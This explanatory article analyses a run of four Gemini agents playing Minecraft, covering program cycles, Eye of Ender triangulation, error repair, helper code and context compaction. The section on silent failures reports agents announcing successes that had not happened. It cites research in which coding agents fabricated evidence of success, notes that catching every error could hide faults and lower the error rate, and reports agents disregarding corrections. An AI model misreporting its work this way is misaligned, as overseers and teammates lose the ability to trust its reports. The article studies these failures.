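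If an agent tested a digging function on one block before sending its player into a mine, it was following this advice, and we can't know from the run whether it would have done so unprompted. The agents still had to work out the hard part themselves. They were told to "verify results", but not which result to check after lighting a portal or how to write the check.

### How long each cycle took

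Faldor and colleagues report that programs were running for about 40 percent of the players' time. This figure, combined with the length of the run and the number of programs, gives the average length of a cycle.

| Quantity | Value | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 27.23 hours | Reported |
| Total time for four players | About 109 player-hours | Calculated: 4 × 27.23 |
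| Programs | 2,783 | Reported |
| Average time per full cycle | About 141 seconds | Calculated |
| Average running time | About 56 seconds | Calculated: 40 percent of the cycle |
| Median running time | 33.5 seconds | Reported |
| Average time between programs | About 85 seconds | Calculated: 60 percent of the cycle |
| Calls to the model | Roughly 24,000 | Reported |
| Calls per program | About 8.6 | Calculated |

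The average running time is well above the median of 33.5 seconds because some programs ran for much longer. If every program had stopped within the default limit of 60 seconds, the average could not have been higher than about 47 seconds. It was higher, so the agents must have raised the limit for some programs.

The average gap of 85 seconds between programs includes everything from reading the last result to sending new code. It also includes the six server restarts, which add less than two seconds to the average. An agent usually called the model several times before sending its next program. If the agents made all their calls during these gaps, each call took about ten seconds, including any tool use.

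The game updates about 1,700 times in 85 seconds, which is a very long time in combat. On Easy, a zombie can hit roughly once a second, and each hit takes about 2.5 of an unarmoured player's 20 health points. It could kill an idle player in under ten seconds, about as long as one call to the model takes.

An agent therefore couldn't direct a fight blow by blow. It had to program the whole fight in advance, including when to hit, eat and retreat, and make sure the player would be safe when the program ended. It could have the player wall itself in before the code finished, or leave defensive code running. A harness can also let the model plan while the player acts, and interrupt a program that is going badly, but the model would still be too slow to dodge a fireball.

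The delay also affects how long a program should be. If the gap stayed at 85 seconds, a player running ten-second programs would be idle for almost 90 percent of the time. With five-minute programs, the idle share would fall to about 22 percent, but a mistake in the first few seconds could go uncorrected for nearly five minutes. Short programs are better for trying an uncertain idea, and long ones for work the agent already knows how to do.

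The 605 deaths come to about one for every 4.6 programs. That figure includes both players who died while idle and those who died in the middle of a program, so it doesn't show how many deaths the delay caused. The delay did make deaths harder to recover from. By default, Mineflayer respawns a dead player automatically, so an agent may learn only from its next result that the player is back at its bed with an empty inventory. Dropped items vanish after five minutes, which is only about two average cycles, so an agent that spent the first cycle finding out what had happened had one left to get the items back.

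## One program worked through: locating the stronghold

The long pauses between programs matter less when one program can do a whole job. janesick ran such a program 10 hours and 45 minutes into the run to find the stronghold. A thrown Eye of Ender shows the direction of the nearest stronghold but not the distance, so one throw gives only a line on the map. janesick had thrown an eye from another place a few minutes earlier. The new program threw a second, measured its direction and calculated where the two lines crossed.

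This method also saves eyes. An eye has a 20 percent chance of shattering each time a player throws it, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Eye of Ender*. A player who threw one every 200 blocks on the way to a stronghold 1,300 blocks away would make about six throws and lose more than one eye on average. With two throws, the average loss is 0.4.

### Measuring the eye's flight

The program first throws an Eye of Ender by using the item in the player's hand. For up to 4.5 seconds, a loop then checks every 50 milliseconds for an eye within 30 blocks of the player and saves the time and the eye's position to four decimal places. Sampling faster would not help, because the game updates only every 50 milliseconds. The loop has time for about 90 samples, but the eye flies for only two or three seconds before it hovers and then drops or shatters.

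Each position has three coordinates: x increases toward the east, z increases toward the south, and y is height. Only x and z help locate the stronghold. According to a bug report at Mojang, the studio that develops Minecraft, eyes have aimed at height 0 since version 1.19, however deep the stronghold is.

Faldor and colleagues print a shortened version of the program, without the lines that turn the samples into a direction. The usual way is to subtract an early position from a later one and divide by the distance between them:

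u = Δx / √(Δx² + Δz²)

w = Δz / √(Δx² + Δz²)

Here Δx and Δz are the changes in x and z. An eye that moves 3.885 blocks east and 11.354 blocks north travels 12 blocks in the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). The second number is negative because z decreases toward the north. The pair describes an arrow one block long, so multiplying both numbers by 100 gives the changes in x and z over 100 blocks in that direction.

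### Finding where the lines cross

A starting point and a direction together make a *ray*, a line that begins at one point and continues forever. Call the start of the first ray (x₁, z₁) and its direction (u₁, w₁), and use the number 2 for the second ray. After t₁ blocks, the first ray has reached the point (x₁ + t₁u₁, z₁ + t₁w₁). Where the rays cross, both have the same x and the same z:

x₁ + t₁u₁ = x₂ + t₂u₂

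z₁ + t₁w₁ = z₂ + t₂w₂

The two throws supply everything except the distances t₁ and t₂. To remove t₂, multiply the first equation by w₂ and the second by u₂, then subtract one from the other. This leaves

t₁ = [u₂(z₂ − z₁) − w₂(x₂ − x₁)] / D

where

D = u₂w₁ − u₁w₂

D is the *determinant* of the two equations, a number that shows whether they have exactly one solution. Because both arrows are one block long, its size equals the sine of the angle between the rays. That size is 1 for rays at right angles and 0 for parallel rays, which either never meet or lie on the same line.

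The program checks the determinant before it divides:

```javascript
const det = ux1 * (-uz2) - uz1 * (-ux2);
if (Math.abs(det) > 1e-6) {
```

The first line calculates D. The second lets the program continue only if D differs from zero by more than a millionth. Without this check, the program could have reported a meaningless position when the rays were parallel, because JavaScript doesn't stop with an error when it divides by zero but returns "Infinity" or "NaN" (not a number).

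janesick's first ray started at (17.5, −164.526) and had the direction (0.323733, −0.946149). Following it for 1,280.4 blocks gives

x = 17.5 + 1,280.4 × 0.323733 = 432.0

z = −164.526 − 1,280.4 × 0.946149 = −1,376.0

This matches the crossing Faldor and colleagues report, (432, −1376). They don't give the numbers for the second throw, so suppose janesick made it 200 blocks east of the first. An eye aimed at the same point would then fly in the direction (0.1743, −0.9847). The determinant would be 0.1538, which means an angle of about 9 degrees between the two directions. The formula then gives t₁ = 0.9847 × 200 / 0.1538, or about 1,280 blocks.

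### How a small error grows

If a ray points slightly in the wrong direction, it drifts further from its target with every block. For a small error δ, measured in radians, the sideways miss after d blocks is approximately

miss = d × δ

An error of one degree (0.01745 radians) puts a ray 22 blocks off course after 1,280 blocks. Sailors have the same problem when they work out their position from compass bearings to landmarks. Burch's *Notes on Bearing Fix Accuracy* gives the rule of thumb that an error of six degrees causes a sideways miss of a tenth of the distance.

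The angle between the rays can make this much worse. Suppose that the first ray is exact and the second misses the target by a small distance m. The calculated crossing still lies on the first ray, but it slides along it until it meets the second. Each block of sliding closes only sin θ blocks of the gap, where θ is the angle between the rays. The crossing therefore moves by

slide = m / sin θ = d × δ / sin θ

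The determinant is in the denominator again, since its absolute value is sin θ. The table gives the slide in blocks for a target 1,280 blocks away.

| Angle between the rays | Error of 0.1° | Error of 0.01° | Error of 0.001° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 30° | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 10° | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 5° | 25.6 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| 1° | 128 | 12.8 | 1.3 |

The program's check on the determinant doesn't protect against this. Its threshold of a millionth corresponds to an angle of only 0.00006 degrees between the two throws. Throws from spots one block apart would pass easily, even though an error of 0.001 degrees would then move the crossing by nearly 30 blocks. The check only prevents division by a number very close to zero, so the agent still has to walk far enough between throws.

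*Locating Strongholds with Triangulation and Estimating Measurement Error* (PixelRayn, 2025) studies the same problem for human players. It adds small random errors to the measurements many times, calculates the stronghold's position each time and looks at how widely the results spread. In its example, the player makes two throws about 110 blocks apart, and the directions differ by 3.5 degrees. By the formula above, an error of 0.1 degrees in one direction would move the crossing by roughly 45 blocks.

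That is close to the 43 blocks between janesick's crossing and the portal room at (463, −1406). A poor measurement could therefore have caused the whole gap, but the first ray suggests it didn't.

### What the eye was aiming at

Minecraft divides its world into *chunks*, columns of terrain 16 blocks wide and 16 blocks long. Both of janesick's coordinates are multiples of 16 (432 = 27 × 16 and 1,376 = 86 × 16), so the crossing is at the corner of a chunk. A random whole-number position has a 1 in 256 chance of falling on such a corner.

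Eyes of Ender do aim at chunk corners. Strongholds begin with a spiral staircase, and Mojang's bug report *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner* describes how eyes lead to the north-west corner of the staircase's chunk instead of to the staircase itself. It lists version 1.20.4, which the Gemini run used, among those affected. The staircase is always four blocks east and four blocks south of that corner, so in this world it would be at (436, −1372).

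The portal room is in yet another place. It never appears within five rooms of the first staircase, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Stronghold*, and the whole structure can extend up to 112 blocks horizontally, so a gap of 43 blocks is ordinary. Even a perfect measurement would have led janesick to the chunk corner, because the eyes point there and not to the portal room.

The first ray passes about 0.015 blocks from the chunk corner, so the program's measurement of its direction was off by 0.0007 degrees. The ray misses the portal room by almost 20 blocks. If the eye had been aiming at that room, the error would have been 0.85 degrees, over a thousand times as large.

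An error that large is very unlikely with this data. Minecraft servers send small movements in steps of 1/4096 of a block, according to voidminecraft's *Entities*, which documents a later version of the game. An error of one step over a 12-block flight changes the direction by about 0.001 degrees. The first ray was about as accurate as the server's data allowed, and the layout of the stronghold accounts for nearly all of the 43 blocks.

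An agent that knew about the corners could have learned more from the first throw. The three nearest strongholds in a Java Edition world lie between 1,280 and 2,816 blocks from its centre. In that range, janesick's first ray passes within 0.05 blocks of only two chunk corners, the reported crossing and one at (640, −1984). The agent would still have needed a second throw to choose between them, but a rough one would have been enough. The lines Faldor and colleagues print use only the ordinary two-ray method, so they don't show whether Gemini knew this rule.

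The remaining gap still mattered because the portal room was deep underground, at height −30, and a player who digs straight down at the chunk corner can miss the staircase. But once the players were close enough, their programs could search for the blocks of the portal's frame.

### What the code added to the model's knowledge

The model could not have followed the eye closely without code, because the eye would have dropped or shattered before a single call to the model finished. The program could take dozens of readings during one flight while the model waited.

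Human players usually turn to face the eye and read their viewing angle from a screen of technical data. Ecosyste.ms' *Ninjabrain Bot* describes a popular calculator for speedrunners, in which they enter how accurately they can do this. Typical errors range from 0.05 to 0.2 degrees with a wide field of view. Players who zoom in and correct for fractions of a pixel can reduce this to between 0.005 and 0.01 degrees. janesick's first ray was several times more accurate than that, partly because the program read the eye's position directly and didn't have to aim.

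Numerical precision mattered too. If janesick had rounded the first direction to (0.32, −0.95), the ray would have missed the target by about six blocks. With the second throw 200 blocks to the east, the same rounding would have moved the crossing by about 40 blocks. JavaScript avoids such errors because it keeps about 16 significant digits throughout the calculation.

janesick typed the first ray's four numbers into the code of the second program, with a comment saying what they were. Saving them on the global object would have been safer, because a copying mistake could have made the result wrong without causing an error message.

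The two-throw method almost certainly came from the model's training data. PixelRayn traces it back to at least 2013 and notes that players have passed it on for so long that nobody knows who invented it. The agents had a web search tool, but Faldor and colleagues found no network requests in any of the agents' programs and no mention of a web source in their chat.

Gemini's task also required knowing that the flight of an eye reveals a direction, that height doesn't matter, and what name the game's data uses for the eye. PixelRayn had published JavaScript code for the geometry, but the existing calculators for players start from an angle that a person has measured. janesick's program had to get the direction from a moving object through Mineflayer and then combine it with the earlier throw.

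## Finding and repairing errors

The program that located the stronghold worked, but Faldor and colleagues report that 22 percent of the 2,783 programs, or about 612, ended in an error. That comes to one error every two to three minutes across the team, and one about every eleven minutes for each agent.

Faldor and colleagues don't report how many of these errors the agents repaired, or how many attempts a repair took. The figure therefore shows how often the agents had something to fix, but not how well they fixed it. After an error, an agent could have corrected the code at once, failed several more times, or given up and done something else. The order of the errors would help distinguish these cases. If errors occurred at random, three programs in a row would fail only about 1 percent of the time, so frequent long runs of errors would suggest that repairs were failing.

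The other 78 percent of programs didn't all succeed, since a program can finish normally without doing its job, which doesn't count as an error. But a program that collects seven pieces of iron and crashes while reaching for the eighth counts as an error, even though the player has nearly all the iron it needs.

The table sorts failures by how they show, because that is what an agent has to start from.

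| Failure | What the agent sees | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | The program stops and prints a fault | A missing block, item or route, or a wrongly used function | Correct the code or get what is missing |
| Timeout | The time limit passes without a result | A long job, or a wait for something that never happens | Raise the limit, split the job or add a way out of the wait |
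| Leftover code | The player moves unexpectedly, or a new program's walk breaks off | An earlier program is still running | Make old code check whether it should stop |
| Silent failure | The program finishes normally, perhaps with a report of success | The code never checked the result in the game | Read the result back from the game before reporting it |

### Errors with a message

The earlier example of a program that mines iron ore prints a message and stops if there is no ore nearby. Suppose an agent left out that check. Mineflayer's search returns an empty value called *null* when it finds nothing, and a later line asks for the ore's position. The program would stop there with this message:

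```
TypeError: Cannot read properties of null (reading 'position')
```

This message is useful because it shows what the code was trying to read and that there was nothing to read it from. The quickest repair is to put the check back, but that only prevents the crash. The player still has no iron, so the agent also has to search a larger area or send the player somewhere else.

Some errors come from the way the library behaves. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia reported a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, which Faldor and colleagues don't describe. The team had already made iron tools, so the quirk can't have blocked all crafting. It may have been the misleading quantity setting in the crafting function, but other oddities would fit just as well.

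A quirk like this is harder to find than a misspelt name because the code can look correct. Even a model familiar with Mineflayer had to run code to learn how this copy of the library behaved. A simple test is to craft one item and compare the player's inventory before and after. gyldenia found the quirk early, when the team still had nearly all of its crafting to do. At its average pace over the whole run, gyldenia would have written only about eight programs in 19 minutes.

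### Timeouts and leftover code

A timeout gives an agent less information about what went wrong. A program could exceed its time limit because the job was long, a loop never ended, or the code was waiting for an event that never happened. Raising the limit is the right repair for a long job, but if the program is stuck, the agent only waits longer to find out.

An agent can tell whether a program needs more time or is stuck if the program records its progress. Suppose a program is smelting eight pieces of iron and stores its count of finished pieces on the global object. If the count has reached six, the furnace is working and the program needs more time, but if it is still zero, the furnace may have no fuel.

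The time limit lets the agent carry on, but it doesn't necessarily stop the code. JavaScript has no general command for halting an asynchronous function from outside, so a loop that has timed out can keep running in the bot. Two programs may then be controlling one player. For example, an old loop might chase zombies while a new program tries to walk the player to a chest. Each walking command replaces the one before it, so the player turns back and forth, and the new program may stop with an error because its destination changed. The error message is accurate, but rewriting the new program won't help because the older one caused the problem.

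Faldor and colleagues describe a counter that makes leftover code stop itself. The following lines, which are an illustration and not code from the run, show how this can work:

```javascript
global.job = (global.job || 0) + 1
const myJob = global.job

while (global.job === myJob) {
  const zombie = bot.nearestEntity(e => e.name === 'zombie')
  if (zombie) bot.attack(zombie)
  await bot.waitForTicks(10)
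}
```

The first program raises the counter from zero to one and saves a copy of the new value. Its loop runs as long as the counter matches the copy. When the next program starts, it raises the counter to two. The counter then no longer matches the first program's copy, so the old loop ends within half a second.

This works only if every program raises the counter and old code checks it often enough. A program that is making the player take a long walk won't reach its next check until the walk ends. The counter can also stop code that should keep running, such as a loop that makes the player eat when hungry, so an agent needs a separate counter for background jobs.

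### Silent failures and false reports

One of auratian's programs announced a success that had not happened. The correction came two minutes later and blamed an "unguarded script branch". A branch is a part of a program that should run only under a certain condition, and a guard is the check for that condition. This invented example has the same kind of fault:

```javascript
try {
  await bot.placeBlock(support, side)
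} catch (error) {
  console.log(error.message)
}
bot.chat('Obsidian placed')
```

The program tries to place a block against a support. If that fails, the "catch" part prints the error and the program continues. The last line therefore announces the obsidian whether or not it is there. A better version looks at the block before sending the message:

```javascript
const placed = bot.blockAt(support.position.plus(side))
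if (placed && placed.name === 'obsidian') {
  bot.chat('Obsidian placed')
}
```

Catching errors is often sensible, because one blocked placement shouldn't end a long building job. But it can also hide errors. An agent could bring its error rate close to zero by catching everything, without making its programs any better, which is another reason not to treat the 22 percent as a measure of programming skill.

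The other false report came one second after janesick burned to death, when it announced that it was returning with blaze powder. The timing suggests that the message was out of date. An agent bases a report on the last result it has read, and its player can die before the report goes out. A program that counted the blaze powder in the inventory immediately before sending the message would have been much less likely to make this mistake.

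gyldenia challenged the report within three minutes. Minecraft normally announces deaths in the chat, so janesick's teammates could have seen that the two messages didn't fit together. The speed mattered because the dropped powder would soon vanish, and a team that believes its powder is on the way has no reason to go and look for it.

The agents' instructions told them to verify results and report honestly. Neither of these reports looks like an attempt to deceive, since a missing check explains one and old information probably explains the other. But coding agents do sometimes invent successes. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs in which agents worked on computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. In 26 percent of the failed runs, the agent supported a claim of success with fabricated evidence, usually after the run could no longer succeed.

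The same study includes an example of how a silent failure can affect many later steps. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a *repository*, a folder in which a program called Git tracks changes. At its second step, the agent entered a command to move into the repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. An error message appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work in Git. If the agent had printed the name of the current folder after step two, it could have avoided writing the site in the wrong place.

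In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent typically made its decisive mistake at step 7, but the first visible sign of it came around step 16. Minecraft agents face a similar delay when, for example, they don't notice a gap in a shelter until a monster walks in at night.

### Research on self-repair

Researchers usually study repair on short programming problems, where *unit tests* can show whether the code works. A unit test runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer.

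In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models run their own code, explain in ordinary language what it did, and revise it if the explanation didn't match the task. The models learned to do this from a few worked examples in the prompt, without extra training. The researchers compare the method to rubber duck debugging, in which programmers find their mistakes by explaining the code line by line to a toy duck.

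In one example, the model had to query a database for customers who had both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". Its first query found customers with either kind of order. The query ran without an error and returned a plausible list of names, so only the explanation revealed the mistake. The second query looked for a single order with both labels, which is impossible, so it returned nothing. The third query made a list of customers for each label and kept the names on both lists.

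The method improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percent on a set of database questions without unit tests, and by 9 percent on the hardest of them. On tasks with unit tests, it improved accuracy by up to 12 percent. On one of these tasks, translating programs from C++ to Python, explaining the code without debugging it improved accuracy by only 2 to 3 percent. A model could improve more when it also had outside evidence that its code was wrong.

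*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) describes two other studies from 2023 that were more sceptical. Huang and colleagues cautioned that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Olausson and colleagues compared repairing a program with spending a similar amount of computing on fresh attempts. They found that GPT-4 benefited substantially from repair, while weaker models often failed to improve their programs or even made them worse.

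Arimbur repeated this kind of test with seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 164 short Python problems, a model had one attempt and up to four repairs. Before each repair, it received its previous code and the error message. Repairs raised every model's score, by between 4.9 and 17.1 percentage points.

For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 percent of the problems through repair and 90.9 percent through fresh attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 76.8 percent through repair and 79.9 percent through fresh attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh attempts used a setting that makes a model's output more random. Still, error messages seem to help models more when the models are better at interpreting them.

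The kind of error made a large difference:

| Kind of error | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| Use of a name that doesn't exist | About 77 percent |
| Code that breaks the rules of the language | About 66 percent |
| Code that runs but gives the wrong output | About 45 percent |

An error message about an unknown name identifies the fault, whereas a failed test shows only that the answer was wrong. On a second set of mostly shorter problems, the models repaired about 63 percent of wrong outputs. Arimbur suggests that mistakes are easier to find in shorter programs, which would help agents that write a few lines at a time.

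These results suggest that the 22 percent of Minecraft programs that ended in an error were often the easier ones to repair. Silent failures are harder to repair than even the case in the last row of the table, because the models in that test were told that their output was wrong, while the Minecraft agent first has to suspect a problem.

These studies tested older models on small problems, so they don't give a repair rate for Gemini 4 Argon. They are better evidence about which kinds of feedback help.

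### When another attempt stops helping

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive models in six set-ups for writing code, writing tests and translating programs, with up to ten repairs allowed. The first three or four repairs brought most of the improvement, and the gains fell to almost nothing soon after the fifth to seventh repair.

They also found that the design of the feedback mattered more than the choice of model. In one version of a set-up, the model could see the unit tests from the beginning, and the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6 percent on average. In the other version, it saw test results only after its first attempt, and the increase was 871 percent. This repair helped more because the first failure supplied information the model had lacked. Some of the errors in the Minecraft run may also have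 come from missing information, when running a program was the quickest way to find out what the library required.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the falling value of repeated repairs with a curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the effectiveness at the start, and λ sets how fast it falls. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, or about 0.693/λ. For one version of GPT-3.5, λ was 1.33, so effectiveness halved in about half an attempt. For Codestral, a model made for programming, λ was 0.34, so it halved in about two attempts. Most of the 18 models lost 60 to 80 percent of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem so quickly that there was no curve to fit.

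The repair success rate can fall from one attempt to the next even if the model gets no worse at debugging, because the easy faults tend to be repaired first. Suppose a model has 100 faults to repair. Half are easy, with an 80 percent chance of being repaired at each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. On average, the first attempt repairs 45 faults, the second repairs about 23 percent of those that remain, and the third repairs only about 13 percent of the rest.

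Adnan and Kuhn also tested whether a fresh start would help. They gave nine models the same total of six attempts, but partway through they erased the conversation and restarted from the original problem. All nine solved more problems when the restart came at the point where the curve predicted an 80 percent loss of effectiveness. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 72.6 to 81.7 percent. An earlier restart helped seven models and slightly hurt two. The failed attempts seem to have kept the models on the wrong approach, because erasing the conversation should have made little difference if only hard faults had remained.

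An agent can waste even more time if it misunderstands the fault. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, an agent tried to use "sudo", a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights. Sudo wasn't installed, so the agent got an error saying that the program couldn't be found. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and built everything somewhere else.

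Agents kept repairing the wrong problem in 24 percent of the failed runs, but these runs accounted for 39 percent of all the steps taken after a run could no longer succeed. The agents typically continued for another 21 steps after that point. If each step took as long as an average Minecraft program, the player would lose about 49 minutes.

Agents made errors in successful runs as well as failed ones, and 71 percent of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of trouble were also about equally common in both groups, but agents responded to such a sign while there was still time in 92 percent of the successful runs, compared with 37 percent of the failed runs. Harder tasks may explain part of this gap, since a sign of trouble is easier to act on when the agent understands the task.

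Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed ones took twelve. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. An earlier study by Bouzenia and Pradel, which *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) summarises, found that agents in failed runs tended to repeat actions and leave their fixes untested.

Outside help can break such a pattern, but only if the agent accepts it. *Wink* (2026) studied coding agents that were given instructions to get them back on course. In a sample of successful recoveries, 39 percent were escapes from an endless loop, and 26 percent followed a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. The most common reason for failing to recover, at 37 percent, was that the agent disregarded the correction. The four Minecraft players could correct one another, as gyldenia did with janesick. An agent working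 alone doesn't have this source of feedback, although a teammate could be wrong too.

After two or three failed repairs, an agent does better to gather new evidence than to write another variation. If a player can't reach a chest, for example, its agent could print the blocks around the player, check for leftover code or try walking to a nearer point. Each of these can rule out a cause, while a fourth version of the walking program may only fail in the same way.

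### How well Minecraft supports repair

Minecraft gave the agents much of what the research suggests they need. Feedback was usually quick, and JavaScript and Mineflayer could often give a specific reason for a failure, such as a missing ingredient or a route that didn't exist. Most importantly, a program could check the server's record of whether a block was there or a player had died, so the agents didn't have to rely on their own opinion of the code.

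Minecraft provided no unit tests for the agents' programs. To check that a shelter was closed on every side or that a chest held enough food for the next trip, an agent had to decide what counted as success and write the test itself, and it could get either wrong. The game gave even less feedback on a mistaken strategy, because a program could do exactly what its agent intended and still move the team toward the wrong goal.

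Failure could also have much worse consequences than in a programming test, where a model that gets a Python problem wrong loses some computing time and can try again from the same starting point. A faulty Minecraft program could get a player killed, and its agent then had to recover the lost items as well as repair the code.

The agents couldn't repeat a failure under the same conditions. Suppose a player dies while fighting a blaze, and its agent changes the program so that the player retreats earlier. If the player survives the next fight, the change may have worked, or there may have been fewer blazes. A programmer would normally run both versions many times from the same saved world. The agents had only one world, which kept changing while they worked.

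## Keeping working code, notes and the goal for 27 hours

After repairing a program, an agent also had to keep the repair. Its *working text*, everything the model reads at each call, carried over from one program to the next, but from time to time the agent had to replace it with a summary. If a fix was only in the working text, the agent could lose it at that point and have to find the same fault again.

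### Where the agents could keep things

Information could outlast a single program in several places:

| Place | What it could hold | What could erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Working text | Recent programs, results and reasoning | Replacement by a summary |
| Global object | Helper functions, coordinates, counters | A restart of the bot's software |
| Workspace files | The text of programs and tools, with earlier versions | Deletion by the agent |
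| Private memory | One agent's unfinished work and next steps | Changes by that agent |
| Shared memory | Locations, lessons and tool quirks for the whole team | Changes by any agent |
| Game world | Chests, portals, tunnels and carried items | Monsters, fire, explosions and server failures |

Programs couldn't write files, so to keep a helper function, the agent had to save the code on its own cloud machine and send it to the bot again after a restart. The workspace on that machine had *version control*, which keeps earlier versions of each file. If a new version of a mining function kept getting stuck, the agent could go back to the last one that worked. Faldor and colleagues list the workspace among the agents' tools but don't report how much game code the agents kept there.

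The game world also served as a memory. Once the Nether portal was standing, no agent needed to remember how to build it, and a program could check whether the blocks were still there. But the world doesn't record what things are for. The server sends a chest's contents only when a player opens it, so an agent without a note of the coordinates couldn't tell a closed chest with 15 ender pearls from any other.

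After a failure, the game world went back to its last five-minute save, but the agents' notes, which were on other machines, did not. For example, a player might put pearls in a chest and its agent might write down the location two minutes before the server fails. After the restart, the pearls may be back in the player's inventory while the note still lists them in the chest. Agents therefore had to check their notes against the world after each of the six restarts.

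### Helper functions

Faldor and colleagues report that 146 pieces of code and data stayed available from one program to the next, and that 42 of these were helper functions. One of the helpers counted items. The following version is an illustration, not code from the run:

```javascript
global.countItem = (bot, name) =>
  bot.inventory.items()
    .filter(item => item.name === name)
    .reduce((total, item) => total + item.count, 0)
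```

Minecraft stores items in stacks, so a player with 100 blocks of cobblestone has one stack of 64 and another of 36. A program that looked only at the first stack would report 64. The helper adds up all the stacks, and any later program can get the total with one line:

```javascript
console.log(global.countItem(bot, 'cobblestone'))
```

The helper receives the bot as an input each time because Mineflayer creates a new bot whenever the player has to log in again. A helper that still used the old bot would read an inventory that no longer changes.

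All four agents used a helper function with the fix for Mineflayer's crafting quirk, which appears in 655 programs (24 percent). Another helper, the counter that makes leftover code stop itself, appears in 1,519 programs (55 percent). janesick's stronghold program probably used this counter too, because the loop that followed the eye checked a function called "isCancelled" before each reading.

These figures show that the fixes lasted and that the crafting fix spread through the team, but not how many errors the helpers prevented. An agent might put the same opening lines in every program, even those that never craft anything. Reuse can also spread mistakes, since a fault in a widely used helper affects every program that calls it.

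Another helper was a background loop that kept a player afloat in water. A player has 15 seconds of air underwater and then loses two health points a second, so a player with full health drowns in about 25 seconds. The average gap between programs was 85 seconds, so without the loop, a player left in deep water could drown long before the next program arrived.

The agents also had a helper for timed walking, which presumably ended a walk after a set time. Without such a limit, the pathfinding plugin could get stuck on one blocked route and use up all the time the agent had allowed for the program.

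Voyager automatically retrieved programs suited to each new task from its skill library, whereas the Gemini agents decided for themselves what to keep and when to use it. The agents also kept current values and loops that were still running, as well as finished code.

The agents' general instructions were to build and refine tools when manual actions limited their speed or reliability, so they didn't come up with the habit of keeping tools on their own. They did choose which tools to build, and nobody told them to write a crafting fix or a stop counter.

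### Notes for the team

The agents also had instructions to record game mechanics, strategies and workarounds in the shared memory so that they wouldn't run into the same obstacle twice. The instructions didn't otherwise specify what the notes should contain. The agents recorded the quirks of their tools and posted the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers.

The agents also used their losses to write rules for the team. After a Ghast's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items, auratian posted a lesson for everyone, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix. The other agents could then avoid the same mistake.

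Agents used the chat for urgent news, but it was a poor place to store information. Messages reached an agent with the output of its next program, so they became part of its working text and could be lost when that text was lost. The server also logged the chat, and the instructions explained where the server recorded the game, so an agent could look up an old message if it knew the message existed.

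Some information was useful only for a few minutes. On the way to the stronghold, auratian drowned eight blocks from bulicame while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender. janesick and auratian messaged bulicame with the location and the deadline for reaching it. bulicame recovered every eye with about two and a half minutes left, roughly the length of an average program cycle.

That location was no longer useful once bulicame had the eyes, but the crafting workaround stayed valid for the whole run. A note about a place or an item therefore needs a timestamp, so a later reader can judge whether it still applies. Outdated notes are more harmful in a shared memory, because four agents may act on them instead of one.

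### Context compaction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Context compaction* replaces a long working text with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the model writes a summary when the remaining space falls below a threshold. The agent then works from the summary and its most recent exchanges, which it keeps word for word.

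According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction has become a routine part of long tasks, and many agents start it well before they run out of space because models can get worse as their working text grows. An external memory instead keeps the full notes outside the working text, and the agent looks them up when it needs them. The Gemini agents used both methods.

Faldor and colleagues don't report how often the agents compacted their text, but the token counts allow a rough estimate. The four players made roughly 24,000 model calls, which took in about 1.35 billion tokens, or about 56,000 per call. The agents wrote about 16 million tokens, including 4 million of reasoning before answering. The other 12 million or so were programs, notes and messages, about 3 million per agent.

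If all of this entered the working text, each agent's own writing would have filled the space about 27 times, or about once an hour. This assumes that the text grew from almost nothing to 112,000 tokens before each compaction, which would produce the average of 56,000. Program results also took up space, so the true number was probably higher.

The number of compactions matters because errors can build up. As *RECAP* (2026) explains, each later compaction summarises a text that already includes the previous summary. If a detail had a hypothetical 99 percent chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 76 percent chance of surviving 27. At 90 percent, the chance would fall to 6 percent, so an agent shouldn't rely on summaries for details such as the coordinates of a chest. Agents were instructed to keep in memory whatever had to survive a compaction, such as work in progress and next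 steps.

The damage from a missing note depended on whether the agent could recover the information. An agent that forgot how many eyes were in a chest could open it and count them. One that forgot which caves it had searched might search them again. One that forgot why the team had rejected a plan might try it again, since nothing in the game world would show the reason.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such losses on 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work, choosing only tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful attempt 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then continued from the summary and was allowed only as many actions as the successful attempt had taken from that point.

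The agent finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average and did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, finishing 68.5 percent. Some failures may have come from the strict limit on actions rather than the summaries. In Minecraft, an agent that repeats a search loses time but can usually still finish.

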